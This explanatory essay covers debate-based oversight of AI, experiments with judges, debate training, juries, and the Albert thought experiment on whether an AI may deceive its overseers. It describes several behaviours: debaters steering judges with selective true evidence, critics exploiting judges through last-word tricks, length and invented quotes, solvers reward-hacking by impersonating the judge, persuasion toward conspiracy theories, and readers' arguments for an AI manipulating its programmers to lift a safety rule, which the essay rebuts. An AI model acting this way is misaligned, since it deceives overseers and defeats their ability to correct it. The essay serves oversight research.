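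To get past the lower bound, researchers would need to know something about human judgment beyond the answers people give. Some powerful results about checking a single untrusted speaker rely on having the code of the computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could apply those methods to people, since this would essentially require having the code of human judgment.

### Accepting and rejecting the 200-step refutation

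Overseers should not accept a refutation of a safety claim if its steps rest on fuzzy judgment and a single wrong step would make it fail. The argument against the approval rule is such a refutation if it includes steps like "the reviewers would probably have noticed" and "this monitor is reliable enough". The overseers may find every step plausible, and the second AI may find no error, but neither is good evidence that all 200 steps are true.

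Exact checks don't have this problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use debate only for the less precise ones. The overseers can likewise settle step 112 by counting the unapproved actions in the log. If they settled 190 of the steps exactly, the other ten would still have a ρ of 10. The AI would have to support each of the ten with enough separate evidence that a few mistakes wouldn't matter.

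Brown-Cohen and Irving report that an argument can always be made stable if its basic claims have enough independent evidence behind them. The judge then needs some reason to believe the evidence is independent. For example, if an AI wrote the software that produced ten monitoring reports, those reports don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

Some safety questions may not have a stable argument on one side. The approval rule is unnecessary only if none of the actions it would stop is disastrous. If it would stop 99 actions, the AI has to be right about every one, so ρ is 99. Someone defending the rule needs only one disastrous action, which the judge can check, so ρ is 1. The same limit on sensitivity therefore makes this restriction much easier to defend than to remove.

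Some true arguments lose under these rules, and nobody knows how many. In a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes wrote that the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. It rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes also thought the paper shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is, and Irving agreed.

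The new rules might be worth adopting even if they cause most correct refutations to fail. In the earlier example, a convincing refutation raised the overseers' estimate of the chance that the approval rule is unnecessary only from 10% to 17%. Suppose that 40% of the correct refutations have a stable form, and that the new rules stop 99% of the false ones that would have convinced the overseers. Then *t* falls from 0.9 to 0.36 and *f* from 0.5 to 0.005, and a refutation that survives should raise their estimate to 89%. A refutation that fails should lower it only from 10% to about 7%, because most of the correct ones fail too. The overseers can keep the approval rule after such a failure, but they shouldn't treat the failure as proof that the rule is right.

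### Steering the judge with true statements

A debater can still choose among winning arguments to influence what else the judge believes. In an example from Holland and colleagues, an AI correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

They also describe a case in which every answer is correct. A program has to return any marked entry from a list, and three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half. If the program searches at random, its answer comes from the fuller half three times in four. An observer who at first thought either half equally likely to be the fuller one should be 75% sure which it is after one answer, and 99.6% sure after five independent answers from the same half. A program that chose where to search could change these odds to send any signal, and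 every entry it returned would still be correct.

The main theorem of Holland and colleagues applies to the 2023 rules for noisy judgments. In it, a debater shifts each probability slightly in one direction, by too little for its opponent to prove an error. This hardly affects the verdict, but over many rounds it gradually reveals some hidden fact. With the constants in the 2023 proof, each shift must be smaller than 1/2,400, so revealing one yes-or-no fact would take on the order of millions of rounds. The theorem also measures what someone could infer from the debate record, but not whether a judge's beliefs would change. Choosing evidence, as in the bridge example, is probably the greater practical danger, because a debater can do it in a single round.

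The October 2026 rules leave this choice open as well, because the AI decides how to break down its claim. Suppose a hardware fault caused an outage, and overseers ask the AI whether it did. The AI could prove this from temperature readings, or from repair reports that also describe engineers waiting hours for human approval. Both arguments could be accurate and stable, and both would win, but the repair reports would also turn the overseers against the approval rule.

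Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy: letting the opponent also challenge the average error over a run of recent rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds can reveal a steady shift one-tenth the size of the smallest that a single round can reveal, though it makes more work for the judge. This can catch a debater that keeps shading its probabilities in the same direction, but not one that gives exact probabilities for carefully chosen evidence, because there is no error to average.

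## Experiments with judges and dishonest advocates

The proofs behind these debate rules treat the judge's final decision as correct. Early experiments with real judges gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Later researchers hid the text from the judge. As Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show the judge certified quotes from it. With the text hidden, Michael's team (2023) and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, both found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being right. But when the judge could see everything, Kenton, Siegel and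 colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no consistent gain over judges who answered alone. Some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments probably came from quotes the judge could not otherwise see.

### Human judges

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on 507 people without hiding a text from them. In their paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 plays every debater and consultant. The questions cover ten technical topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror-image molecules.

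Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. After reading three rounds of debate, with at most 100 words per turn, they chose again. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest side cited Concorde, which was already carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest side argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

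Of the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 51.3% were right beforehand and 48.8% afterwards. The changes of mind behind these averages are more informative:

| | Began wrong and switched to the right answer | Began right and switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
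| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

For overseers who start out believing a safety claim, the first column corresponds to *t* and the second to *f*. For debate the ratio is about 3.3, so overseers who change their minds after a debate should raise their estimate of the chance that the claim is false from 10% to 27%. For consultancy the ratio is about 0.9, so a change of mind is no evidence that the claim is false. Yet consultancy raised people's average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68.

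A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the procedure made no difference. After a correction for the number of tests, it is 0.028 for debate and 1.0 for consultancy. This is fairly good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but it doesn't show how far. The estimate of *f* rests on four people. With numbers this small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 9, which would put the overseers' new estimate between 12% and 50%. The final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it isn't clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% after consultancy.

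Accuracy improved most among people who started with the wrong general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they still chose the false statement more than half the time. If overseers misunderstand an AI's general capabilities, a debate about one action may leave most of them mistaken about that action too.

Another 89 participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result provides little support for that claim.

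After debate, confident answers were more likely to be right. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the question in groups, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of the 28% given with a confidence of at least 85. Overseers could act only on these confident answers, but they would still be right only three times as often as they were wrong. They would need a ratio of about 170 to be 95% sure that the approval rule is unnecessary.

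### Persuasion without an opponent

An AI that sends its overseers a 200-step argument, with no second AI to answer it, is in the consultant's position. The conspiracy-theory experiments described near the beginning tested this arrangement on many more people. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026) reported three of them, with 2,724 Americans.

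The researchers kept only participants who had rated the likelihood of their chosen theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, which excluded firm believers and firm sceptics. They randomly assigned GPT-4o a side to argue, and the conversation ran until the participant had sent ten messages or ended it.

With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. One participant's belief in a theory about government "chemtrails" rose from 49 to 99 after the AI described supposedly classified documents and independent laboratory tests. Arguing for one theory also raised belief in others the conversation had not mentioned.

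If nearly all the theories were false, these results give rough estimates of *t* and *f*, but their ratio depends on how large a shift counts as convincing someone. Small shifts were more common when the AI argued for a theory. If only shifts of at least 40 points count, the shares given earlier make the ratio about 2, which would raise overseers' confidence from 10% to only 18%.

The instruction to use only accurate arguments weakened the case for the theories partly because, in about 15% of those conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory. Often it began by supporting the theory and turned against it as it set out the facts. But it didn't need false claims to persuade people. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments.

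The correction mentioned earlier began with a notice that some of the AI's claims had been false, and participants had to show that they understood this before the second conversation. Belief fell by 17.7 points among participants who had talked to the model without safeguards and by 14.6 points among those who had talked to the standard model.

In these corrections, the researchers told the participants which AI had misled them. Overseers who hear two AIs contradict each other don't have this information. The researchers did not test whether a dishonest "correction" of true claims would have worked just as well.

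### Arguing against one's own beliefs

An AI assigned the false side of a debate isn't lying if it believes that side is right. Most debate experiments don't check whether it does. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured what the models believed before they debated.

The researchers put 300 moral dilemmas and disputed opinions to four models, asking each question five times and then in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a consistent answer. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. They won more often when they argued for what they believed, and were also more persuasive on that side in consultancy.

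Another AI then compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it. It rated the arguments against the model's view higher, especially for clarity and relevance. Overseers who judge arguments by their clarity might therefore prefer the insincere ones.

Carro and colleagues take the higher win rate as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If an AI's beliefs are usually correct, a handicap in arguing against them would keep *f* below *t*. But the questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment could not measure either number. The judge may also have picked the sincere argument because it already shared the debaters' moral views. And the handicap would not apply to an obfuscated argument whose author sincerely believes each step.

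A further result weakens the hope that debaters who can choose a side will choose the true one. Models picked a side after reading a description of the judge, written so that the judge would probably disagree with them. They tended to pick the side they expected the judge to like. The judge itself was instructed to stay objective. When debaters spoke in turn, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage.

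### AI judges

People can't read every debate that a training run produces, so most practical plans use an AI as the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* also tested several models in this role, on the same ten topics. These are the results for six of them when the researchers did not give them any belief to start with:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
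| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, are statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little.

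To test judges that start out mistaken, the researchers wrote a general belief, either true or false, into each judge's instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. When it was given a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, so the debate seems to have strengthened whichever belief the judge started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so it is hard to know how much the results reflect belief and how much they reflect obedience.

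*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for such mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had an AI solve programming problems and visual puzzles, and had a second copy of the same model, the critic, agree or disagree with each solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge they tried, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two it made no measurable difference.

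Only the three successful pairings met both conditions, a critic better than the judge and a judge who checks. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once there was a critic, summarising its objection as testimony. The researchers suggest testing both conditions before relying on a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the test takes little effort.

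The critic mainly lowered *f*. In the successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the earlier example, lowering *f* by 10 points, from 0.5 to 0.4, while *t* stays at 0.9 would raise the overseers' estimate only from 17% to 20%.

A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal neither helped nor hurt. That may not hold for debaters trained to win, who have a stronger incentive to write misleading critiques.

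### Training debaters to win

Most of the debaters so far were ordinary models following a prompt. Training debaters to win is a harder test because it reinforces whatever wins, including judge exploitation, which means winning through the judge's errors and biases instead of by being right. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had an encouraging early result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their training made the judge more accurate on reading-comprehension questions, where earlier attempts at training had not significantly helped.

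Two projects in 2026 trained debaters on mathematics, where the researchers could measure accuracy with an answer key that the judge never saw. In both, a model solved a problem, the same model in a second role criticised the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, used a model with 30 billion parameters for the debaters and one with eight billion for the judge. The solver's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but less than it did when the rewards came from the answer key. Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly and emphatically. When it had two turns, it learned to say in the first that the solution appeared correct and to call it wrong in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.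 The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, so *t* fell.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which gave the critic the last word and rewarded it only when the judge rejected the solution. They report results from one random seed and advise against reading too much into them. They also note that the solver kept improving as the verdicts got worse, because a better solution still improved its chances. A company that only wants a better solver might tolerate bad verdicts, but overseers can't if they rely on a debate's verdict to decide whether to drop the approval rule.

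The larger project, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), had a better outcome. It trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned reward hacking, which means earning high rewards without doing the task well, by writing remarks into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, which means that training against a fixed judge pushed *f* up.

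With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed near their initial accuracy for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the rewards, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the two. The solver's accuracy also stayed near that peak, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important than the two extra points. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

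This success depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. But a word limit also restricts an honest critic who needs space to explain a subtle error, much as the character limits did in the 2020 physics debates.

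The rewards had more influence than the instructions. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got a higher reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and once revealed this by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but later in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly. That is mildly reassuring, but an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal that an AI has learned and is hiding.

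Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, accuracy rose nearly to what the normal judge had achieved without a reply, although the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

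Another experiment used the answer key to train critics directly. Critics rewarded for telling right solutions from wrong ones learned to do so, but those rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or inconsistent. An honest AI may therefore correctly identify a refutation as wrong and still be unable to convince a weak judge.

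### Systematic errors and juries

Even for a judge who is wrong about only 1% of questions, *f* could be close to 1 if a dishonest debater can work out which questions those are and steer every debate towards them. For example, if overseers habitually assume that a missing log entry means nothing happened, an AI that knew this would not need to fool them about anything else.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five weaknesses in human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, difficulty in reasoning about what would otherwise have happened, and a lack of the expertise needed to check the work. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury of varied judges might reduce the danger.

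*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* tries to solve the problem through the rules instead. It assumes that a person is wrong about at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One AI defends a statement, and the other may tamper with some of the judgments that the debate relies on, so the defender needs an argument that holds even if a few judgments are wrong. This is much like the stable arguments that the 2025 and 2026 rules require. The method depends on errors being rare, but the wrong general beliefs in the human experiments were not rare.

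The mathematical case for juries goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet. If judges err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single judge, and the majority of a large enough group is almost never wrong. If every judge were right 57.6% of the time, as after the debates above, the majority of three judges would be right 61% of the time and the majority of 101 about 94%. But if each judge is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. People who started with the wrong general belief were right 44.4% of the time after a debate, and the majority of 101 such judges would be right only about 13% of the time.

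*Jury theorems* argues that the conclusion that large crowds are nearly infallible is wrong in almost all real applications. Judges who read the same debate see the same misleading points, and they often share background beliefs. If an AI finds an error that most of the judges make, adding similar judges makes the AI more likely to win.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* includes a test of small, simulated juries. The researchers took people who had read the same debate, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three, and counted each group's majority answer. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the best result for human judges in the paper. Both gains have a p-value of 0.028, but after the debate the two methods differed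 by only two groups out of 72.

The makeup of the jury affected accuracy far more than the method of counting votes. With weighted voting, juries were correct 86.1% of the time when most members had started with the right general belief, and 44.4% when most had started with the wrong one. Overseers don't know in advance whether most of them are starting with the right belief.

Discussion did not clearly improve the judges' accuracy. When human judges talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When they instead discussed the question with two AIs, one arguing for each answer, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a rise that could easily be due to chance.

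The same paper has evidence that discussion can favour the wrong side, although this comes from panels of AI judges and not from people. The researchers set up panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with a true general belief in their instructions and some with a false one. Judges in the minority often gave in during discussion, and those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong:

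| Panel | Minority judges who were right and gave in | Minority judges who were wrong and gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the three-judge panels of identical models, the judges who were right gave in more often even though they had been more confident. After controlling for confidence, their odds of giving in were about twice as high, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Another possible explanation is that the copies with a false belief followed their instructions more firmly.

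Varied panels, which mixed models from three companies and gave them different personas, reversed the pattern. For panels of seven, discussion raised the accuracy of the varied panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, and the difference between varied and identical judges was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which helped. Panels of seven did not reliably beat panels of three.

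Requiring a panel of three identical models to reach a consensus lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels that started with a correct majority abandoned the correct answer during discussion. Overseers deciding on the approval rule would do better to write down their votes before discussing the debate, and to treat a lone dissenter's giving in afterwards as only weak evidence that the dissenter was wrong.

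The AIs that debated before all these juries argued fixed, assigned statements and knew nothing about the individual judges. An AI trained against a particular jury would search for an error its members shared, but none of these debaters did.

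## Should an AI ever be permitted to lie to its overseers?

The dishonest debaters in these experiments argued for false answers because researchers told them to. Developers also have to decide what an AI may do when nobody has assigned it a side and it concludes that lying to its overseers would benefit them.

### Albert's two presentations

Reay (2014), in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, imagined a case that makes lying look about as attractive as it can. Albert is a young AI that wants to do good. Its programmers let it improve itself only slowly so they can check each change, and Albert supports this because it knows it might make mistakes. While they are out for coffee, it finds signs on the internet of another AI, Bertram, which a Japanese financial company is allowing to improve itself as fast as it can. Albert expects Bertram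 to overtake it soon and sees this as a serious threat.

Albert prepares an accurate, even-handed presentation that asks the programmers to let it improve faster. They have signed a contract that requires an oversight committee's approval, so Albert predicts that they will follow the procedure and hope for the best, even though it believes they would prefer the results of acting now. Albert therefore prepares a second presentation, which echoes horror films the programmers have seen and exploits gaps in their understanding of exponential growth, and predicts that this one will work. Reay asks which presentation a truly friendly AI would show.

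The second presentation might contain no false statements, but it is still deceptive if it works by giving the programmers a false idea of how fast Bertram will grow. An AI would be in Albert's position if it sincerely believed that the approval rule would lead to disaster and knew that an honest argument against the rule would fail.

### The case for letting Albert deceive

Some readers thought Albert should use the second presentation. One of them described a starker choice, in which telling the truth brings a 99% chance that everyone dies and deception brings a 99% chance that everyone is saved. That reader thought an AI that told the truth there would not be friendly at all. Another raised the old question of what to tell a murderer at the door who asks whether your friend is inside, and thought preserving life should come before honesty.

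Deception might even respect the programmers' wishes. Albert could predict how they would feel after Bertram had taken over. If they would regret their caution more than they now object to haste, even after allowing for the chance that the disaster never happens, then they are refusing only because abstract evidence doesn't move them enough. On this view, Albert would be choosing as they would if they were wiser and braver.

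A third argument is that Albert can't avoid influencing the programmers. If it can predict their response to every possible presentation, then picking a presentation also means picking their response. Even choosing slides over plain text will change what they do. An AI can't obey a ban on influence, so it might as well use its influence for good.

This last argument is right about influence but doesn't justify the horror films. Programmers would probably not mind learning that Albert had chosen slides because they were clearer, but they would mind learning that it had chosen an image because it frightened them or a graph because they would misread it. One reader doubted that anyone could write a rule against "gaming" people, and the line between these kinds of influence is indeed hard to define, whereas a rule against saying what one believes to be false is much easier to write.

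The same reader also argued that a ban on lying would be pointless, because a friendly AI should be free to do whatever is necessary and an unfriendly one will do harm whatever its rules are. If so, the ban would restrict only friendly AIs, which don't need it.

### What overseers lose by allowing it

The trouble with this argument is that it leaves out the listeners, who don't know which kind of AI they have.

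Suppose the programmers are 90% sure that Albert means well, and half of all presentations like this one leave out something important. They ask Albert whether this one does. If a well-meaning AI never lies, it will answer "no" only when nothing important is missing, which is 45 cases in 100. A hostile AI will answer "no" in all ten of its cases, and in five of them the answer will be true. The answer "no" is then true in 50 cases out of 55, so after hearing it the programmers should be 91% confident that nothing important is missing, up from 50%.

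Now suppose a well-meaning AI is allowed to lie for its overseers' good, and does so whenever it has left something out for the same reason. All 100 AIs will answer "no", so the programmers can't rely on the assurance even when it comes from a well-meaning AI, and their confidence should stay at 50%. Even if they were certain that Albert means well, they would still have to doubt it whenever it might think the stakes were high enough to justify a lie, and the stakes are highest when the question is whether to lift a safety rule.

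Permitting lies also makes a caught lie weaker evidence that an AI is hostile. Suppose overseers would catch a hostile AI lying in 20% of cases, and a well-meaning AI that is free to lie in 5%. If one AI in ten is hostile, a caught lie means a 31% chance that the AI is hostile, and overseers might reasonably accept its explanation that it lied for their own good. If a ban made well-meaning AIs lie so rarely that overseers caught them in only 0.1% of cases, a caught lie would mean a 96% chance. The ban would therefore help overseers identify hostile AIs even if those AIs ignored it.

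Albert would also find it hard to benefit from a permission that everyone knew about. The second presentation works because the programmers don't expect Albert to manipulate them. If they knew that it was free to do so in an emergency, they would distrust any presentation about an emergency, including the accurate one. Albert might then fail to convince them about Bertram even if Bertram was as dangerous as Albert thought.

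### When the well-meaning AI is wrong

Albert supports slow improvement because it may be making mistakes it can't see. As one reader pointed out, listening to the programmers matters only when they disagree with Albert. If Albert overrides them whenever it feels sure enough, they can no longer correct its most confident mistakes.

Another reader rewrote the story so that Albert concludes its programmers really want massive quantities of opiates, and changed little else. Albert still respects them, still predicts that they won't act in their own best interests, and still finds a contract in the way. An AI that has misunderstood what people want can follow the same reasoning as one that has understood them.

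If good reasons for deception are rare, even a small error rate would do a lot of damage. Suppose one situation in 1,000 calls for deceiving the overseers, and a well-meaning AI always recognises it but also mistakenly sees a reason to deceive in 1% of the other situations. It would deceive its overseers wrongly about ten times for every time it was right to. A careful AI could raise its standard of proof, but its overseers would have no way to check that it had.

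Bertram might not be real. In one variation, the programmers leak incomplete information about Bertram to see how Albert reacts, and the Japanese company is about to switch Bertram off. Albert can't ask the programmers about this without revealing what it is considering.

One reader suggested that Albert automatically text the programmers whenever it starts to consider manipulating them. The programmers would then learn that Albert thinks the danger is serious enough to justify deceiving them, which is useful evidence, and they could decide for themselves whether to call the committee. Reay replied to such suggestions by asking readers to assume that the only two options are manipulation and something terrible.

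Even on that assumption, a developer has to choose a single policy for every situation the AI may meet, not just for the emergency. One reader accepted that manipulation might be best in the rare bad case, but thought Albert should still commit in advance never to do it, because being willing to manipulate would make it less trustworthy everywhere else. Reay asked whether the commitment should end once the AI was much wiser than any human, perhaps with a "coming of age" ceremony. Another reader answered that an AI is most dangerous at that point, and would postpone the ceremony indefinitely.

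Banning lies may lead to disaster if Albert is right about Bertram and the committee takes a month. But the programmers can reduce that risk by setting up an emergency procedure in advance, which doesn't require them to doubt everything Albert tells them.

### Kant, Bok and Shiffrin

The murderer at the door comes from a dispute between Immanuel Kant and the French writer Benjamin Constant. In *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy* (1797), Kant argued that you may not lie even to the murderer. He thought a lie wrongs people in general because it weakens trust in statements, and so in contracts and everything else that depends on them. He also held that liars share responsibility for what follows. If you say that your friend has gone out, not knowing that he really has, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him, Kant holds you partly to blame for his death.

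Few people accept this verdict, but the argument about responsibility fits Albert better than it fits the householder. If Albert shows the accurate presentation and the programmers free it by mistake, they made that decision knowing the facts. If Albert manipulates them, it has in effect made the decision alone, based on a forecast that nobody else has checked.

Constant held that people owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it. This explains why lying to the murderer seems acceptable, but it doesn't excuse lying to overseers, who have a legitimate job to do and can't do it without true answers. Someone can therefore reject Kant's conclusion about the murderer and still think an AI shouldn't lie to its overseers. Constant's excuse would apply better if the overseers were planning a massacre. Even then, the AI could refuse to help or to answer. The householder may not have that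 option, because silence could give the friend away.

Sissela Bok's *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978) allows some lies. Bok starts from a presumption against lying, partly because liars tend to overrate the good their lies will do and overlook the damage to trust. She thinks anyone considering a lie should first look for a truthful alternative, then ask whether they could justify the lie to a public of reasonable people, including people who imagine themselves as the ones deceived.

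Albert's deception does badly on this test. Albert had truthful alternatives, and a reasonable public would realise that permission for Albert would also cover every AI that was wrongly sure of itself. Other deceptions could pass, because Bok is more favourable to practices that people can debate openly and agree to in advance. For example, overseers might agree that one AI will sometimes lie to them in an exercise that tests whether they notice.

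Seana Shiffrin's *Speech Matters* (2014) argues that lying is wrong because people can't look into each other's minds and depend on sincere statements to learn what others think. A liar misuses the one tool suited to this purpose and makes it less reliable, whether or not anyone believes the lie. In some settings, such as a play, nobody is entitled to assume that speakers mean what they say, so a false statement there is not a lie. Shiffrin treats the murderer's question similarly, since he can't reasonably expect help with a murder. But even a wrongdoer must be able to rely on some statements, or he could never trust an offer to end a fight.

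Shiffrin's account is the most useful of these for overseers because it is about whether a listener can learn what a speaker thinks. It also explains why lying does harm even when an overseer already distrusts the AI, because the two can build trust only if there is some kind of statement that the AI doesn't use for lying. Bok's test adds the overseers' point of view, which Albert's own calculation leaves out.

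### Honesty and truthfulness

A ban on lying is hard to enforce if nobody can tell what an AI believes. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes truthfulness as a standard that avoids this problem. The paper calls an AI honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if it says only what is true. An AI that mistakes a plane for a bird and says "it's a bird" is honest but not truthful.

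Evans and colleagues give two reasons for judging AIs by truthfulness rather than honesty. First, an evaluator can compare a statement with the world without having to work out what it means for an AI to believe something. Second, if an AI is rewarded for making a false statement but has to believe whatever it says, training may lead it to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". For example, an AI that had come to believe the approval rule was unnecessary, because it was rewarded for believing so, would pass any test of its sincerity.

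No AI can be right about everything, so they propose that an AI should avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard would become stricter as AI improved, so repeating a common superstition might be blameless one year and negligent a few years later.

Evans and colleagues think this standard can be stricter than the one people apply to each other. Legal and social penalties for lying often depend on whether the speaker meant to deceive, and it is unclear how to apply that test to an AI. Personal liability may also deter a company's employees from fraud, but an AI has no such liability. A single system could tell personalised lies to millions of people. Strict rules should also be less burdensome when they apply to AIs. An AI might be able to meet a standard that would be too much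 to ask of a person, its right to lie may matter less than a person's, and evaluators can monitor it more closely and automate much of the work.

Such a standard would help overseers, but less in the hardest cases. In an obfuscated argument with 256 statements and one hidden error, each statement has a better than 99% chance of being true, so none of them is negligent on its own. The conclusion is negligent, because the AI knows it is false. But overseers could enforce the standard only if they already knew the conclusion was false, and they wanted the argument to settle whether it was. The standard also wouldn't cover an AI that truthfully reports how many of its routine requests reviewers approved and keeps quiet about the rest, because that AI makes no false statement.

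Someone also has to decide what counts as true. *Truthful AI* proposes bodies that would rule on disputed statements and certify AI systems, but warns that political interests could capture them and use them for censorship or propaganda. This could also happen on a smaller scale inside a company. If the overseers decide that the approval rule is necessary and punish the AI for "falsely" denying it, they will never hear from an AI that has correctly noticed a mistake. Evans and colleagues want AIs to be free, and even encouraged, to propose alternative views.

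### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Two leading developers have published the rules they want their models to follow, and both reject Albert's second presentation.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes close to an absolute ban on lying. Anthropic wants Claude basically never to lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and counts white lies and misleading true statements as violations. Honesty is not formally one of the constitution's hard constraints, the short list of things Claude must never do whatever the argument for them, but Anthropic describes it as close to one. Claude may persuade people with evidence and sound arguments but not by exploiting their biases. One test is whether Claude would be comfortable telling people how it was influencing them. Albert's horror-film references would probably fail this test, because they would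 stop working if Albert explained them to its programmers.

Anthropic accepts that Claude might conclude that escaping human control would do good, and might even be in a position to know that it was right. It still asks Claude to stay within human oversight, because people don't have Claude's evidence and need to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have.

OpenAI rewrote its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the five values that now organise the Spec is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Truthfulness about what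 the model does is the important part for overseers, since it covers an AI's reports of its own actions.

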